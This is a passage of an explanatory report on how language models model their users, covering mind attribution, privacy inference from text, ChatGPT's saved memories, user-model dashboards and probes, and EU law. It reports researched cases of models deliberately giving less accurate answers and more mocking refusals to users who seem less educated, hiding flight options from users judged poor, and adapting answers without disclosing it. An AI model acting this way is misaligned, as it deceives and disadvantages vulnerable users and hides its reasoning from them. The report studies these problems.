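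This defence of users holds only as long as their predictions come true. Alice can reasonably say that Pepper thinks the bowl is in the second cabinet, since this lets her predict what Pepper will say if she asks. But GPT-4o often stated correctly that Mary didn't know about the mouldy crisps and then called it unreasonable of her to buy them. A user who expected it to reason like a person with that belief would have been wrong. Successful predictions also don't justify further conclusions, such as that Pepper is fond of Alice or would keep her secrets.

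Van der Meulen and colleagues advise developers, "Do not fake it". They accept that seeming human raises trust, but say a system shouldn't encourage unfounded assumptions about how human it is. They offer two solutions. The first is for users to learn how a particular system works, building up what the researchers call a "theory of AI mind", while the system makes its intentions clear and explains how it has interpreted the user. The second, which is much harder, is for developers to build a system that works so much like a person that people's usual expectations are correct. The robot at the festival would fail the "Do not fake it" standard as a product, because its talk of the actor's thoughts was scripted.

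### Training a model not to claim a mind

Developers can make language models fake less by training them not to say that they are conscious or have feelings. But a model that learns not to attribute mental states to itself might become worse at attributing them to users, because in people, thinking about one's own mind is closely related to thinking about other minds.

Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, compared three small open models from the Llama and Gemma families with versions in which they had suppressed the internal signal for refusing harmful requests, to approximate the models without their safety training. The altered models attributed much more mind to themselves, but their scores on three theory of mind tests, including SimpleToM, did not change significantly.

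In a follow-up, *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) added a version they pushed directly towards saying it is conscious. The models rated how much mind various things have, from 0 to 10, and 500 people answered the same kind of questions.

| Mind attributed to | Ordinary model | Safety signal suppressed | Pushed to claim consciousness | People |
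|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 | – |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
| Other technology | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
| Nature, such as the ocean | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 | 6.25 |

Suppressing the safety signal again left theory of mind largely unaffected. Scores on two tests changed by −1.4 and +0.2 percentage points, neither significantly. Kim and colleagues also represented safety, attributing minds to things, and theory of mind as directions inside Llama-3-8B. Two directions at 90 degrees are unrelated. The training that turns the raw model into an assistant widened the average angle between safety and attributing minds from 100 to 110 degrees, which suggests that the model came to treat attributing minds as slightly unsafe. The angle between safety and theory of mind stayed at 86 degrees.

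It seems that developers can discourage a model from claiming feelings without making it worse at understanding people. But the evidence comes from small models, and suppressing a signal after training isn't the same as never having trained the model to be safe. The result may also depend on how developers do the training. Kim and colleagues report that all the models they first examined got worse at theory of mind when claims of consciousness were suppressed, and that this changed with newer releases. They call separating the two an engineering accomplishment, so developers would be wise to check for it in each new model.

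The training has side effects. The ordinary models attribute considerably less mind to animals than people do, which could matter if a user asks how to treat a pet or whether fish feel pain. In the first study, they also attributed less mind than people did to chatbots, technology and nature, but those differences were tiny in the follow-up. The models were also less inclined than people to express spiritual beliefs. On a scale from −1 to 1, their average answer to whether there is life after death was −0.73, compared with 0.61 for people. Kim and colleagues worry that the training will limit how well models discuss religion, although a model doesn't have to be religious to discuss it.

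Making models claim consciousness would be a poor remedy. In the follow-up, it brought their answers on religion and several other subjects closer to people's, but it also made them attribute almost as much mind to chatbots as to people, whereas the people surveyed gave chatbots 2.57. A chatbot that talked like that would encourage the assumptions developers are trying to prevent.

Training a model to make only modest claims about itself may also do less than developers hope. If Macrine's hypothesis is correct, users respond to fluent, attentive conversation, which a model can still provide while denying that it has feelings.

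### Asking a machine about people

Some children already prefer a machine's opinion about other people to a parent's. SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes an experiment by Kim Astor and colleagues at Uppsala University with 70 children aged six and eight. Each child had 21 questions and chose whether to put each one to ChatGPT, which spoke through a tablet, or to a parent, who waited by a phone in another room. A third of the questions were about facts, a third about the child's own life, and a third about other people, such as what it means if someone looks at you a lot but says nothing.

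The researchers scored preferences from −7 (always the parent) to 7 (always ChatGPT). The table converts the average scores into how many of the seven questions went to ChatGPT.

| Questions about | Six-year-olds | Eight-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Other people | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| The child's own life | 2.2 | 1.4 |

The children treated questions about people much like questions about the moon. One of them explained, "The AI knows more about everything, but my mom knows more about me." That division is sensible for facts, but the meaning of a stare depends on who is staring and what happened at school that day, which a parent is more likely to know. ChatGPT had the child's name and interests, but the researchers had told it not to ask follow-up questions, so it couldn't get that context.

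Of the eight-year-olds, 94% said that the AI could make mistakes. But justified trust also requires knowing which of its answers to doubt. The experiment measured which source the children chose, not how good the answers were.

It also doesn't show that children depend on chatbots. The children had just spent about five minutes chatting with ChatGPT, which may have made it more attractive, and it may have been new to them. All lived in one Swedish university city. Nobody asked them why they chose as they did, and some may have found it less embarrassing to ask a machine. SmarterArticles reports that the researchers are concerned that, in the longer term, AI could influence "the conceptual language through which" children "learn to understand others".

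To show dependence, researchers would need evidence that people who confide in machines turn to other people less, or become worse at understanding them. A survey can't establish this by itself. If young people with AI companions are lonelier than others, the companions may have replaced their friends, or loneliness may have led them to the companions. Moving to a new town could also cause both the loneliness and the use of a companion. An experiment would have to assign some people to use a companion and others not to, and follow both groups for months.

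People may become attached to a machine that has little theory of mind, since repeated use mattered more than personalisation in Akbulut and colleagues' experiment. Once they are attached, a companion with better theory of mind could suggest that a lonely user ring a friend, or it could learn which remarks keep her from hanging up. To find out which their product does, developers should measure how often its users see their friends, as well as how long they spend talking to it.

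## What the machine infers about its user: privacy, unequal treatment and control

A companion chatbot that learns what keeps a lonely user talking has a model of her that she can't see. This model affects the chatbot's answers. If the chatbot recommends a hostel because it has inferred that she is poor, a faithful explanation has to mention that inference. She probably won't find out by asking. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) cites research in which language models didn't disclose that they were adapting their answers to the user.

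Much of a user model consists of traits such as age and income, which aren't mental states. But people often consider these traits private, and a machine can use them to guess what someone knows, wants or can afford.

### What ordinary writing gives away

Someone complains online that she always gets stuck at a junction "waiting for a hook turn". She hasn't said where she lives, but GPT-4 infers that it is Melbourne, where drivers use this manoeuvre. The example comes from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), which tested how well language models infer eight traits from 520 people's Reddit comments. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three was right 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (97.8%) and place of birth (92.7%), and worst on education (67.8%) and income (62.5%).

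The researchers worked out the correct answers from the 520 people's comments, with help from web searches and the names of the forums, but did not check them with the people themselves. They counted only traits they were quite certain about. GPT-4's answers therefore usually matched those of careful human investigators for people whose comments revealed personal information. It would presumably do worse on people whose comments reveal little. But it needed about a 240th of the time and a hundredth of the money, so an advertiser or a stalker can now profile people who would not have been worth the effort before.

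Deleting obvious clues only partly protects privacy. After a commercial tool removed places, dates, ages and similar details, GPT-4's accuracy at inferring people's location fell from 86% to about 55%. In another experiment, a chatbot posed as a friendly companion while secretly trying to find out its users' age, sex and where they lived, and it guessed correctly 59.2% of the time. GPT-4 also played the users, so we don't know how well this would work on people.

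Staab and colleagues tested models from 2023, and newer ones can also infer things from pictures. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) reports that in April 2025 people gave OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini photos of dimly lit bars and random street corners, and the models often identified the place.

*InferPriv* (2026) tests whether the messages an assistant writes for its user reveal the user's private traits. For example, an assistant that knows about its user's illness might ask a hotel for a room with a fridge for her medicine. A second model sees only the message and gets three guesses at the trait.

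### What ChatGPT writes down

Some chatbots also save what they learn about their users. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved. They got them from 80 users who had requested their data under European data protection law and donated it to research. In 96% of cases, the researchers found no request to remember anything. (They searched for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed some requests.)

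About half of the memories (52%) described mental states, which Dash and colleagues sorted into categories from research on theory of mind. Of these memories, 73% contained wishes, 16% intentions, 14% emotions and 11% beliefs. One recorded that a user sometimes felt lonely despite having friends and family. OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT shouldn't save sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks. Yet it had saved health information about 35% of the participants.

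Most of the memories were accurate, according to GPT-4o, which rated 77% as stating or summarising what the user had said, 14% as following logically from it, and 9% as having weak support or none. When someone asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. That mistake would be harmless, but an assistant that mistook a complaint about a boss for a wish to resign could keep acting on that error for months.

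Users can read and delete these memories. They can't read the guesses that a model makes while composing an answer and never writes down.

### A dashboard for the user model

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues made such guesses visible in an open model, LLaMa2Chat-13B. They had language models write thousands of conversations with imaginary users of different ages, sexes, education levels and economic status. They then added an unfinished sentence to each conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained linear probes to read the trait from LLaMa2Chat-13B's internal activity at that point. The best probes were right between 94% (sex) and 98% (age) of the time on conversations not used in training.

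The dashboard shows the model's four guesses about the user beside the conversation, each with a confidence percentage, and updates them as she writes. She can click an arrow to set a trait, for instance to make the model 100% confident that she is a woman. The system then shifts the model's internal activity in the corresponding direction and writes a new answer.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the traits that users can change affect the model's answers. For each trait, they collected answers to 30 questions with the trait set to opposite values, then asked GPT-4 which answer was meant for which user. GPT-4 was right between 93% and 100% of the time, so these traits do affect the answers.

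The researchers then had 19 people use the system to get advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, its guesses about age, sex and education were right 78% of the time. Many participants were impressed, but always guessing "adult, graduate, woman" would have been right 86% of the time, because all 19 had degrees, 11 were women and probably none was over 64. The system's guesses were more accurate for men than for women (70.4% against 58.6%, averaged over all turns).

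Even a wrong guess about the user could explain an answer. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the model took him for a woman. When he lowered his economic status on the dashboard, the model planned an eight-day trip instead of the ten-day one he had asked for. A woman was sad to find that she got better answers after setting her sex to male.

Participants strongly wanted to see the user model (6.1 on a 7-point scale) and to be able to change it (6.0), although five found it uncomfortable to see and seven worried about privacy. Ten said they trusted the chatbot more when its model of them was correct. Discovering stereotypes often reduced participants' trust, which seems justified, since they had seen the chatbot treat people unfairly. The increase in trust is harder to justify, because a chatbot that guesses someone's age correctly may still give them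 bad travel advice.

### Reading more than four traits

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) read 13 user traits from three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. These traits include the user's emotional state, her trust in AI, and whether she is looking for the truth or for confirmation. They asked each model multiple-choice questions about the user of a conversation, then trained a small component to compress the model's internal activity into 128 numbers. When they inserted these numbers into a second copy of the model that hadn't seen the conversation, that copy had to give the same answers.

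Editing the numbers changes what the model believes about the user. In Llama-3.1-8B, the edits produced the intended change 78% of the time, compared with 13% for random edits of the same size. (Changing what a model believes about someone's intentions also affected how readily it refused requests.)

Two of the results could be problems for anyone building a dashboard. Probes trained on prompts in which users state or hint at their traits were almost perfect on similar prompts but did poorly on natural conversations. For Llama, the score fell from 0.99 to 0.43, where 1 is perfect. Editing one trait also changed the model's inferences about other traits 37% of the time on average. A user who corrects her income may therefore unknowingly change what the model infers about her education.

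*Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) also read user models in a larger system, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, by training probes to detect assumptions such as that the user wants emotional support. If the model made a given assumption about only one of two users, the best probes would identify that user about 85% of the time. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) proposes Latent Mirror, an interface that would let users inspect and edit a profile built up over months or years, but this is still only an idea. All of these methods need access to a model's internal activity, so users of closed models such as ChatGPT depend on the company to provide it.

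### Worse answers for people who seem less educated

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues tested whether language models endorse more misconceptions when the user seems uneducated, a behaviour they called sandbagging. They compared only "very educated" with "very uneducated" users, and did not report how the models answered without information about the user. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara added this baseline in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024). They put short user biographies before multiple-choice questions and gave them to GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B.

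On TruthfulQA's questions about popular misconceptions, all three models were less accurate when given a biography of a less educated user or a non-native English speaker than when given no biography. On science exam questions, the drop for less educated users was clearest for Claude. Claude also refused almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when given no biography, and some of its refusals mocked the way these users spoke.

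A multiple-choice question has the same correct answer for everyone, so the models can't have been simplifying their answers to help these users. But language models, which tend to exaggerate, wrote most of the biographies, and few people introduce themselves to a chatbot this way. The tested models are also more than two years old, and current ones may not do the same.

Newer models treat some users differently, as Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found in *User awareness in frontier models*. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 the names, email addresses and occupations of 280 people, some real and some invented. The differences between groups were small on average. For example, Claude's confidence that it could solve hard problems was 1.5 percentage points lower when the user was a well-known person in AI.

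Differences between individuals were larger. When a borderline request seemed to come from Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude was suspicious 7.3 percentage points less often than with ordinary users. With Emily Bender, also well known in AI, it was suspicious 14 points more often. In the main experiment, which also used Claude Sonnet 4.6, the models' reasoning mentioned recognising the user in only 0.84% of trials, so someone reading it would rarely learn why the answers differed.

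### Adaptation and discrimination

Adapting an answer to the user isn't wrong in itself. Suppose someone asks how to get to Hawaii, and the model guesses that she has little money. It could give either of these answers:

| | Answer |
|---|---|
| Helpful adaptation | There are direct and connecting flights. Connecting flights are often cheaper, so look at those first if price matters most. |
| Discrimination | There are no direct flights, so you will have to change planes. |

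The second answer is based on a real case. Chen and colleagues' chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights, but after they set the user's economic status to low, it said there were no direct flights.

The first answer changes the emphasis but leaves her the same choices as anyone else. If the model has misjudged her income, she loses only the time it takes to read a sentence. The second answer takes a choice away, and she has no reason to suspect this because the answer looks like a fact about flights. An answer that mentioned only connecting flights would do much the same harm without saying anything false.

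Developers can test for unequal treatment by asking the same question on behalf of different users and comparing the answers. The answers may differ in order, vocabulary and amount of explanation, but they should contain the same facts and options and show the same care, unless the user's situation changes what is true or possible for her.

### What European law covers

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems from using subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A related ban protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or social or economic situation. The Act also bans using AI to infer people's emotions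 at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.

The European Commission's guidelines, also from February 2025, limit the second ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or way of typing. Under this interpretation, the ban stops an employer from using software to detect anger in employees' voices, but not in the wording of their emails. The guidelines aren't binding, and the text of the ban doesn't mention biometric data, so a court could interpret the ban more broadly.

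The EU has since amended the Act. In ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, Philip Haynes, a professor of public policy, explains that the changes delay some requirements, simplify the obligations of smaller organisations and restrict more harmful uses. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release about its June vote, the changes keep the law's main provisions. EUbusiness' *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps comes into force* (2026) reports that the Act has also applied since 2 December 2026 to systems that generate sexually explicit or intimate content without consent. None of these changes addresses what a chatbot may infer from text.

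A text chatbot that infers beliefs is outside the ban on emotion inference, both because it doesn't use biometric data and because beliefs aren't emotions. This helps tutoring programs, which have to work out what a pupil has misunderstood, but it also means the ban doesn't stop an employer's chatbot from working out which employees are thinking of resigning.

The ban on manipulation doesn't depend on the kind of data, so it can apply to text chatbots. But it requires significant harm, which is a high threshold. If a chatbot hides direct flights from people it classifies as poor, each of them might lose a few hours, which would probably not be enough.

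Data protection law also applies, and it allowed participants in Dash and colleagues' study to get copies of the memories stored about them. Those copies don't include guesses that exist only in the model's internal activity while it answers.

### Whether users can have both help and privacy

Modelling users less would be the simplest way to protect them, but it would also make the system less helpful. X-ToM, for example, needed almost three times as many hints without a user model.

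Keeping the user model secret doesn't fully protect privacy. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) shows that an outsider can infer what an assistant has stored about its user by giving it tasks and watching what it chooses. Reducing the stored information's influence on those choices makes this harder, but can also remove useful personalisation.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that 2% of users need a wheelchair, and that an assistant picks a restaurant without steps 95% of the time for them and 40% of the time for everyone else. Each such choice multiplies the odds that the user needs a wheelchair by 0.95 / 0.40 ≈ 2.4. After five independent choices like this, the probability rises from 2% to 61%.

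Now suppose that the assistant ignores the user's wheelchair half of the time. It then picks a suitable restaurant only 67.5% of the time, so on almost one evening in three she arrives at a restaurant she can't enter. Her secret is safer, though, because the same five choices raise the probability that she uses a wheelchair to only 22%.

But people may not want their assistants to know less about them. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences drawn from their conversations. On average, participants were more curious than distressed, though most found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable. Some wanted to correct or remove mistakes. Others didn't mind an accurate inference but wanted to limit who could use it. Participants were much less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps than with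 the company that runs the chatbot.

The study was small, and people who worry most about privacy may not volunteer to share their chat histories. The inferences also came from the researchers' own tool, so they may differ from ChatGPT's. But the answers suggest a better compromise than modelling everyone less. An assistant could use what it infers to help with the current task, save it only with permission, and never pass it on to advertisers.

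Visible, editable user models would help with part of this. They let users correct mistakes, and they exposed unequal treatment that Chen and colleagues hadn't expected. But a dashboard shows only the traits its designers thought of, and deleting a trait doesn't stop the model inferring it again from the next message. The display can also reveal private information to anyone who sees the screen, and one participant pointed out that a poor person might be uncomfortable having to mark herself as poor.

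Editing is an even weaker remedy for unequal answers. The woman who got better advice as a man could improve her answers only by giving the model a false picture of herself, and women without a dashboard would still get the worse ones. The developer has to correct this in the model, and can test for such differences before release with invented users, without collecting anyone's personal data.
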